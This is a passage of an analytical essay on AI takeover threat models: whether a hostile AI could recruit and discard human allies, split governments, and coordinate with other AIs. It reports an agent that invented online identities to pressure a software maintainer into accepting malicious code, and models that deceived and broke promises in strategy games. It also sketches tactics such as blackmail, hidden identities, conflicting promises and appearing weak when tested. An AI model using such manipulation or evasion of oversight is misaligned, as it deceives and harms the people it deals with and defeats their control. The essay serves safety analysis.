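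The sixth coalition succeeded in 1813 and 1814, partly because Napoleon had lost most of a huge army in Russia. His opponents had also copied some of his methods. In the summer of 1813 they agreed to retreat whenever Napoleon led an attack in person and to fight the armies commanded by his marshals. That October their combined forces beat him at Leipzig. At Chaumont the following March, Austria, Britain, Prussia and Russia each promised to keep 150,000 men in the war and not to make a separate peace. Britain also paid large subsidies to the other three.

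Even then the coalition was fragile. In January 1815 Britain and Austria signed a secret treaty with France against Russia and Prussia, because the victors were quarrelling over Poland and Saxony. Napoleon returned from exile in March, found a copy in Paris and sent it to the Russian tsar to split his enemies. The tsar stayed in the coalition, evidently because he feared Napoleon more than he resented his allies, and the coalition defeated Napoleon at Waterloo.

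The coalitions against France had more than twenty years of war to learn from. Britain was safe behind its navy and Russia was too large to occupy, so each French victory left somebody who could finance or join the next coalition. Napoleon also helped his opponents stay together by rejecting compromise terms in 1813 and 1814 that might have divided them. Humanity might get only one attempt against an AI, and the AI might accept terms that could divide its opponents.

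### Tests of balance-of-power theory

The core claim of balance-of-power theory is that states reliably unite against whoever threatens to dominate them. If this were a general rule, it would be reassuring about an AI that tried to overpower everyone, but political scientists derived it mostly from modern Europe. *The Balance of Power in World History* (Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth, 2007) therefore tested it on eight case studies from elsewhere, including ancient Assyria, Greece, Rome, India and China, the Americas before and after 1492, and East Asia up to 1900.

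They asked whether power in each system stayed divided or one state came to dominate. They also looked for balancing, meaning behaviour that is supposed to prevent domination, such as forming alliances against the strongest state, copying its methods and building up one's own forces. They did not count a state as balancing if it joined the strongest power against a local enemy, because that made domination more likely. This definition is strict, but it fits an AI attack, since a government that accepts the AI's help against a neighbour is not defending humanity.

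The eight cases ended in domination "over and over again". From the same studies, which cover more than 2,000 years, Wohlforth, Little and colleagues concluded in *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History* (2007) that state systems have no general tendency towards balance. *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?* (2009), a Duck of Minerva blog post about a review of four books on the subject, reached a similar conclusion about the stronger versions of the theory but suggested that a weaker one might hold.

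Kaufman and his co-editors suggest several reasons why states fail to balance against a strong power. States leave the task to others, cannot tell early enough who the main threat is, or use the strong power against a hated neighbour. But the editors also say that people attached to their own communities rebel against a conqueror, and that states on the edge of the system, which the conqueror has not yet reached, grow stronger by copying it. Humanity has many local loyalties, but there are no undiscovered states left to join the war on its side.

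The eight cases do not show how likely a particular attempt at domination is to succeed. In China, balancing worked for more than three hundred years, but a single failure was enough for the system to end in an empire. Several rulers who attempted domination before Qin achieved nothing lasting. If the whole system is classified by its outcome, it counts as one success for domination, even though most of the attempts failed.

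### An attacker without a homeland

The Aztecs could have killed every Spaniard in Mexico in 1520 and still faced another expedition, because they could not reach Spain. An AI has no distant country to send reinforcements, so destroying every copy and the machines that could rebuild it would end the war, unless a developer trained a similar system again. But the AI's machines may be harder to find than the Spaniards in the Aztecs' city were, because they could be spread across many countries, including some that refuse to search for them.

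Spain also needed the people it conquered to grow food, mine silver and pay tribute, so its officials had a reason to keep local elites in place and reward useful allies such as Tlaxcala. An early AI without robots would depend on people in a similar way. If it later built machines to do their work, it would lose that reason to reward its allies, and the fate of the Tlaxcalans doesn't indicate how it would treat them then.

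Unfamiliar weapons and tactics worked best at first. Pizarro's ambush succeeded because Atahualpa did not expect so few men to attack him in the middle of his army, but within four years Manco Inca's forces had wiped out several columns of Spanish reinforcements. The Mapuche had generations to adapt because Spanish weapons and tactics changed slowly. An AI that kept improving could replace a method as soon as people learned to counter it. It would also start with an advantage that Cortés and Pizarro lacked, because developers train such systems on a vast written record of how people negotiate, fight and betray each other, including the histories of these conquests.

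## Whether an AI could recruit human allies and hold them

To conquer with local help, Cortés had to find a quarrel, reach one side, win it over with promises, and keep these allies from turning on him while he still needed them. An AI that wanted human allies would have to do much the same. There is now good evidence that AI systems can persuade people and some evidence of how they behave in alliances, but hardly any that one could make a promise a careful government would believe.

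### Finding a quarrel and making contact

Finding a division is probably the easiest step, because the main quarrels between states are public. It is harder to know which government would act on its quarrel, or which minister is secretly unhappy.

An AI with an internet connection can write to anyone, but it needs someone with authority to reply. Holden Karnofsky, who has written about how AIs might defeat humanity, suggests that AIs could start with people who have less authority, recruiting them through deception, blackmail or sincere promises of better treatment after a takeover. These recruits could rent servers and buy property in their own names, so the authorities would see only human owners.

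In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that AI agents had taken unauthorised action on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs of its cybersecurity challenges. Anthropic's model Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the 19 actions. In the worst incident, an agent submitted malicious code to an open-source project, software to which outsiders can propose changes. The agent also invented several online identities and used them to press the project's maintainer, who decides which changes to accept. The maintainer noticed the malicious code and refused.

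The agent was trying to solve a test, and according to the institute's technical paper, quoted by Willison, it is uncertain how far the agent recognised that it was dealing with real people. It needed only one approval from the maintainer, not lasting loyalty. Still, the agent created false supporters to put pressure on a stranger, and an AI could do the same to a government official. One attentive person was enough to stop the agent because the decision was that person's to make.

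### Persuading strangers

The best evidence on persuasion comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which compared leading AI models with several kinds of human persuader in four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. Nobody told them whether they were talking to a person or an AI.

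The table gives the average shift towards the persuader's position, compared with people who had chatted about something unpolitical.

| Persuader | Number of people | Average shift in points |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly recruited online workers | 132 | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 |
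| AI | none | About 13 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics, had about eight paid hours to prepare and could win up to £1,000. Their coaching let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place. No individual persuader reliably did better than the AI average.

The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI's replies to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of factual claims in a conversation was a good predictor of persuasion, but inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and participants could hardly tell them apart. A government could probably remove much of this advantage by answering slowly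 and having someone check the claims.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. A conversation with the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, and one with a professional canvasser raised it by 7 pence.

In September 2026, five to ten months after the political conversations, the researchers contacted participants again and found that the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. They could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect, or any effect of the AI or the humans on donations. An alliance has to last longer than these effects did. An AI could keep talking to its ally, but nobody has yet tested whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect.

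### Alliances in board games

The board game Diplomacy tests alliances more directly. Seven players control European powers before the First World War and negotiate in private, and nothing binds them to their promises. In 2022 Meta introduced Cicero, an AI that combined a language model with a separate planning program and played at a human level. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) reports that a later analysis credited Cicero's success mainly to better strategy and much less to skill in communication.

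Meta built Diplodocus to play a version of the board game Diplomacy in which players can signal their intentions only through their moves. A player quoted in *AI Finds A Way* (2026) adopted a milder form of its alliance play but still avoids the full opening it used as Germany, because that opening commits a player so heavily to one ally. An AI might therefore win some trust through its actions even if nobody believes its messages.

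In human games of Diplomacy, players who discussed particular moves, built rapport or gave reasons tended to gain more territory that game year, according to Li, Ng and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*. The correlations were weak, at 0.24 or less, and players who are already doing well may have more to talk about.

Duffy and colleagues built software that lets ordinary language models play Diplomacy without special training. They tracked four models over eight games each, and the models broke between 35 and 51 percent of their promises. The models kept promises to stay neutral most often, but broke 60 to 78 percent of their promises to support an ally's units or join an attack. Some of these broken promises may have been mistakes, since general-purpose models often gave orders that the rules did not allow.

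In a separate test, an AI playing Turkey had to win over six powers that all considered it an enemy. Lies and apologies worked better than appeals to reason, fairness or empathy. But one small model, Mistral-Small, played all six other powers, so the result may reflect that model more than persuasion in general.

A newer experiment, *Cooperate to Compete* (O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), included people. It introduced a four-player conquest game in which players have secret objectives, see only the territory near their own, and make private, non-binding deals. In 82 games, one person played against three AI models, and the people won 41.5 percent of the time. In matched games without people, the strongest model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, won 44.6 percent from the same starting positions, a difference that could easily be chance. The average for all the models was 22 percent.

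Being able to negotiate raised a typical model's win rate from 12.3 to 22.2 percent. The rate rose to 32.7 percent when O'Neill and colleagues told the model to deceive where necessary. Without that instruction, the models still sent deceptive messages in a fifth of their negotiations, judging by their written reasoning. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in almost a third. Yet it kept 78 percent of its agreements, compared with 65 percent for the human players, although the agreements it broke may have included ones that decided games.

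In one game, an AI playing Yellow used divide and rule throughout, though on a board with only 12 territories. It hid from Blue that their objectives conflicted, allied with both Blue and Green, and then persuaded Blue to attack Green. When Blue betrayed it, Yellow pretended to forgive, used Blue's support for several more turns, and then betrayed Blue to win.

The people were more careful partners than the models. They accepted a first offer without countering in 56 percent of their deals, compared with 80 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. They promised military support in about one in 16 deals, while the models averaged more than one in three. If states let AI systems negotiate for them, an attacker might find those systems easier to recruit than the officials they replaced.

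### From a board game to a government

None of these results shows that an AI could split governments. Survey participants who change their minds about a policy give up nothing, and the largest donation was £1. A minister who sided with a hostile AI would risk prison and might endanger the country. The human persuaders did not include politicians or professional negotiators, who might have done better than debaters.

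Governments also seldom leave decisions to one person. In the trial, 48 percent of participants who had opposed a proposal supported it after talking to the AI. If five ministers each had a veto, were as easy to convert as those participants, and decided independently, the AI would convert all five less than 3 percent of the time. Real ministers influence each other, which could help or hurt the AI, and a dictator may need no one else's agreement. The AI's chances therefore depend partly on a country's constitution and on how many people must approve an unusual order.

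Board games also make betrayal more attractive than it is in politics. The conquest game has a single winner, so every alliance has to end, and the players have no voters, spies or decades-old treaties. They also cannot show a suspicious offer to an outside expert, whereas a government can ask its own analysts or a rival company's AI.

In other respects, the evidence may understate the danger. Duffy and colleagues tested models from 2025, and later ones are much more capable. An AI that had advised a government for months would also be in a better position than a stranger with 14 minutes, because officials would have seen it give good advice many times.

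### How AI 2027 uses rivalry

AI 2027, a fictional scenario, describes such an adviser. It illustrates one way an AI could use human rivalry but cannot show that this would work. In the darker ending, an American company finds signs that its best AI is misaligned but continues anyway because a Chinese project is only months behind. The AI's successor gains influence over the government and the armed forces by helping them compete with China, and each country's military build-up becomes a reason for the other's.

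China's leading AI is misaligned too. The two systems eventually arrange a peace agreement under which both governments accept a jointly designed AI, Consensus-1, to enforce the terms. Consensus-1 actually serves a compromise between the two AIs' own goals. Each government believes it is using a loyal AI, first against its rival and then to make peace, so neither knowingly joins a hostile one.

This avoids most of the difficulties of recruiting people, since an AI that officials already trust does not need to make contact or offer a bribe. Vitalik Buterin's reply relied partly on separate local defences that such an AI would not control. Kokotajlo agreed that the United States could build its forces to survive the failure of one company's AIs, but did not expect it to. In the scenario, doing so would slow the country in its race with China, officials have already decided that the AI is safe,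 and the AI is very good at politics.

The weak point in such an alliance may be that the American and Chinese governments each have a strong motive to look for faults in the other's AI. Chinese intelligence would welcome proof that the American system was deceiving its owners. But Washington might dismiss a Chinese warning as an attempt to slow the United States down, so rivalry could help people discover the danger and still keep them from acting on it.

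### Why an ally should expect betrayal

An AI known to be hostile has to offer potential human allies a reward, which usually comes after the victory. By then the AI would be stronger and the ally less useful. In Goldstein's bargaining model, a shift in power gives humanity a reason to attack early because the AI cannot commit its future self to a deal. The same shift gives a potential ally a reason to refuse the AI's offer.

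Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, examines the hope that people and AI will stay on good terms because they need each other. In his model, humans and an AI divide resources of size 1. Without human help, the AI can produce only a fraction *θ* of its full output. If the AI cares nothing for people, it will give up at most 1 − *θ* for their help, because it would do better alone than if it gave up more. If people could also destroy a fraction *γ* of its full output when bargaining fails, the most it would give up is

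1 − *θ* + *γ*.

Mohseni treats humanity as one party, but the formula can also describe a single government that hosts an AI. Suppose the AI would produce only 60 percent as much without the host's electricity, chips and workers. The host could then get up to 40 percent of the resources. Once the AI had robots and data centres elsewhere, it might produce 95 percent as much without the host, which could then get at most 5 percent. If the host's missiles could still destroy a tenth of the AI's output, the host could get up to 15 percent. But as the AI's industry grew, the same missiles would destroy a smaller fraction of it.

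These are upper limits, and an AI that bargained hard would give less. In a further result, groups that can each supply what the AI needs undercut each other until each gets only what it would have had without an agreement. Governments competing to host an AI could therefore end up helping it in return for very little. A host would keep its leverage only if it controlled something the AI could not get elsewhere, or if the possible hosts agreed not to undercut each other.

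In Mohseni's model, people can also stop the AI's growth before it becomes independent. They do so if they expect worse terms later, even when both sides would gain from continuing under a fair agreement. A binding promise would solve this problem, but it would have to bind an AI that might later outwit whoever enforced it. He concludes that people should build such commitments while they still have leverage. People would also need to know when their leverage was running out, and a strong AI that expects them to stop it has a reason to appear weak when they test it.

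An AI with modest goals has less reason to betray its human ally. If it wanted only a few secure data centres, it might find it easier to reward the ally than to fight it. It might also keep early promises to attract further allies, though that reason disappears once it needs no more of them. But the ally cannot inspect the AI's goals, and an AI with unlimited ambitions would claim to have modest ones.

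### Why some would accept anyway

A government can accept an AI's offer even if it expects the AI to betray it. Suppose the AI offers the government 2 now and 10 after victory, and the government would lose 20 if the AI won and took everything. The government thinks there is only a 10 percent chance that the AI would keep its word. An AI victory would then be worth 0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 20 = −17 to the government, plus the 2 it had already received.

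If the government thought its help would raise the AI's chance of winning from 0.3 to 0.6, accepting would be worth 2 − 0.6 × 17 = −8.2 and refusing −0.3 × 20 = −6, so it should refuse. If it thought its help would raise that chance from 0.6 to 0.7, accepting would be worth −9.9 and refusing −12, so it should accept. A government that expects the AI to win anyway can therefore find even a very unreliable offer attractive. An AI might gain more by convincing governments that resistance is hopeless than by convincing them that it is honest.

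The example leaves out the punishment that an ally could expect from other states if the AI lost. A government already losing a war might not care much about that. A leader who expected a coup within weeks might not either, since the AI's help could arrive immediately and its betrayal would come later. A leader's interests may also differ from the country's. A ruler who could escape with a fortune might accept terms disastrous for everyone else.

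An AI can avoid the need for a credible promise by rewarding an ally in advance, with something such as money, a rival's military secrets or tools for finding dissidents. The AI then bears the risk, because the ally may take the reward and report the AI. Exchanging small rewards for small favours reduces the risk for both sides, and each favour gives the AI something it can use to blackmail the ally.

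An AI could avoid the problem of trust by hiding what it is. A company that rents out servers may think its customer is an ordinary business, and an official may think a well-informed anonymous source is a foreign spy. People who do not know they are helping an AI will not ask what it would do with them after winning. This works better for renting computers than for forming an open military alliance, because a government would be unlikely to join one without asking who its partner was.

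### Keeping allies apart and discarding them

An attacker that makes conflicting promises has to prevent its allies from comparing them. In the conquest game, the rules mostly prevented this, because players saw only nearby territory and negotiated in private. With real governments, an AI would have to prevent it without such rules. It could remember every version of its story and talk to all the governments at once, but it could not stop a defector from publishing the messages.

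The more allies an AI recruits, the harder it is to keep its plans secret. If it has ten secret partners and each has an independent 5 percent chance of exposing it in a given month, it has a 40 percent chance of exposure in the first month and a 95 percent chance within six months. The risk would be lower if the partners had as much to hide as the AI. A pivotal offer has an advantage here because the attacker can make it to everyone, though the recipients still have to believe it.

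Discarding an ally is easiest at the end of a conflict. In a game, a player betrayed on the last turn has no chance to retaliate. Cortés's allies could not stop Spain from breaking its treaties once the Aztecs were defeated. An AI that turned on its host too early could lose the computers it was running on, so it would probably wait until it no longer needed them.

Growth can also change how a player sees its partners. In the Diplomacy games that Duffy and colleagues ran, players rated their relations with the other powers, from ally to enemy. For every model except Claude 4 Opus, these ratings fell steeply as the model gained territory, and former friends became enemies. This partly reflects the rules, since a player close to winning has to take territory from somebody, but an AI that wanted all the world's resources would be in a similar position.

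### Whether the AIs would act together

An AI's human allies would have more room to bargain if it had to compete with other AIs. Matthew Barnett, who also took part in the Cortés debate, expects many competing AIs. He points out that wealth, national power and business revenue are unequally distributed, but one person, state or company rarely holds more than 80 percent of the total. He also doubts that copies of a system would automatically take the same side, because developers adapt them differently and each copy might care about its own future. He thinks most AIs would do better by trading under a system of law than by fighting an expensive war.

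Karnofsky instead asks what would happen if AIs with roughly human abilities worked together against people, setting aside whether they would. By his rough estimate, the computing power needed to train the first such system could run several hundred million copies of it for a year, more than a hundred times the number of people in the American armed forces. He thinks a balance of power between companies or governments would not help if their AIs joined forces. Barnett doubts that AIs would work together against people, so he could accept Karnofsky's argument and still think a takeover unlikely.

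*A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* argues that even AIs that share no goals could ally against humans. One argument is that highly intelligent systems would reason in similar ways, so they could predict each other and coordinate without communicating. Another is that they could read each other's code and build a successor that served all of them in agreed proportions. They might also hide messages in ordinary text without people being able to detect them. Nobody has shown that rival AIs could reliably coordinate in either of the first two ways.

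The essay's simpler argument is that powerful parties talk to each other more often and more easily than they talk to the weak. Its example is a tribe trying to set two colonial powers against each other. The powers hate each other, but they trade, negotiate and understand each other's hints. By the time one of them has considered the tribe's offer, the other has heard about it and made a better one.

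A weaker party can sometimes keep its independence when two stronger rivals both need it. After 1701 the Iroquois of north-eastern America kept much of their independence for about sixty years by staying largely neutral between Britain and France. They had something both rivals wanted, and each rival risked pushing them into an alliance with the other if it pressed too hard. This ended when Britain drove France out. People who own chips and power stations could be in a similar position, as long as at least two groups of AIs needed those resources and could not agree to share them.

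A reply to the essay argues that partly aligned AIs would naturally side with humanity, because human interests are what they have in common. The misaligned ones might then form an alliance of necessity, like Germany and Japan in the Second World War. This is plausible if some AIs are partly aligned. If all of them are misaligned, humanity has to offer them something in return for their support.

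### Offers to defecting AIs

In the discussion of Buterin's essay, Tom Davidson asked why misaligned AIs would conspire when one of them could join some people and expose the rest. A conspiracy of AIs, like a human defence, may fail because of a single defector. If five AI systems each had an independent 20 percent chance of accepting a human offer, there would be a 67 percent chance that at least one accepted. Copies of the same model would probably make the same choice, so the number of different systems matters more than the number of copies.

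Davidson pointed out that people can back their offers with courts and laws, while AIs planning to seize power would have little reason to trust each other, because they would be breaking the law and lying to people. He compared them to revolutionaries who turn on each other after winning. People's offers to an AI would not have to be enormous, because an AI that gained less and less from each additional resource might prefer a secure small share to a gamble on a large one.

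Another participant doubted that people would offer the AIs enough, even if doing so would save them. The AIs might want a large share of all future resources. They might also arrange for each to keep some power over the others after a takeover, so that they would not need to trust each other. And if two very capable AIs accused each other of plotting, people might not be able to tell which was right. Davidson answered that some evidence would be simple enough for people to understand, such as evidence that an AI had tried to copy itself out of its developer's computers.

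People also have trouble making credible promises to an AI. A company could pay an AI for information today, but a later government might confiscate the payment or shut the AI down. Legal rights would help only if they were hard to repeal, and giving an AI weapons to protect itself would be reckless. The most credible offers are therefore probably small, such as money the AI could spend at once or a promise to store a copy of it.

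Rewarding AIs for exposing others also requires enough AIs willing to do it. In another part of his model, Mohseni supposes that aligned AIs leave people a share *x* of their resources, while misaligned ones keep everything and so grow faster. The misaligned ones lose this advantage if the chance of catching them times the fraction of their resources that people then confiscate exceeds *x*. For example, if *x* is 0.1, monitors catch half of the misaligned AIs, and each one caught loses half its resources, then the average loss is 0.25 and the misaligned AIs die out.

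If the monitors are themselves AIs, they catch fewer misaligned AIs as misalignment spreads, because misaligned monitors report nobody. With these numbers, monitoring works as long as less than 60 percent of the AIs are misaligned, and above that level the misaligned ones take over. A defecting AI is therefore most useful to people early, while enough honest AIs remain to confirm what it reports.
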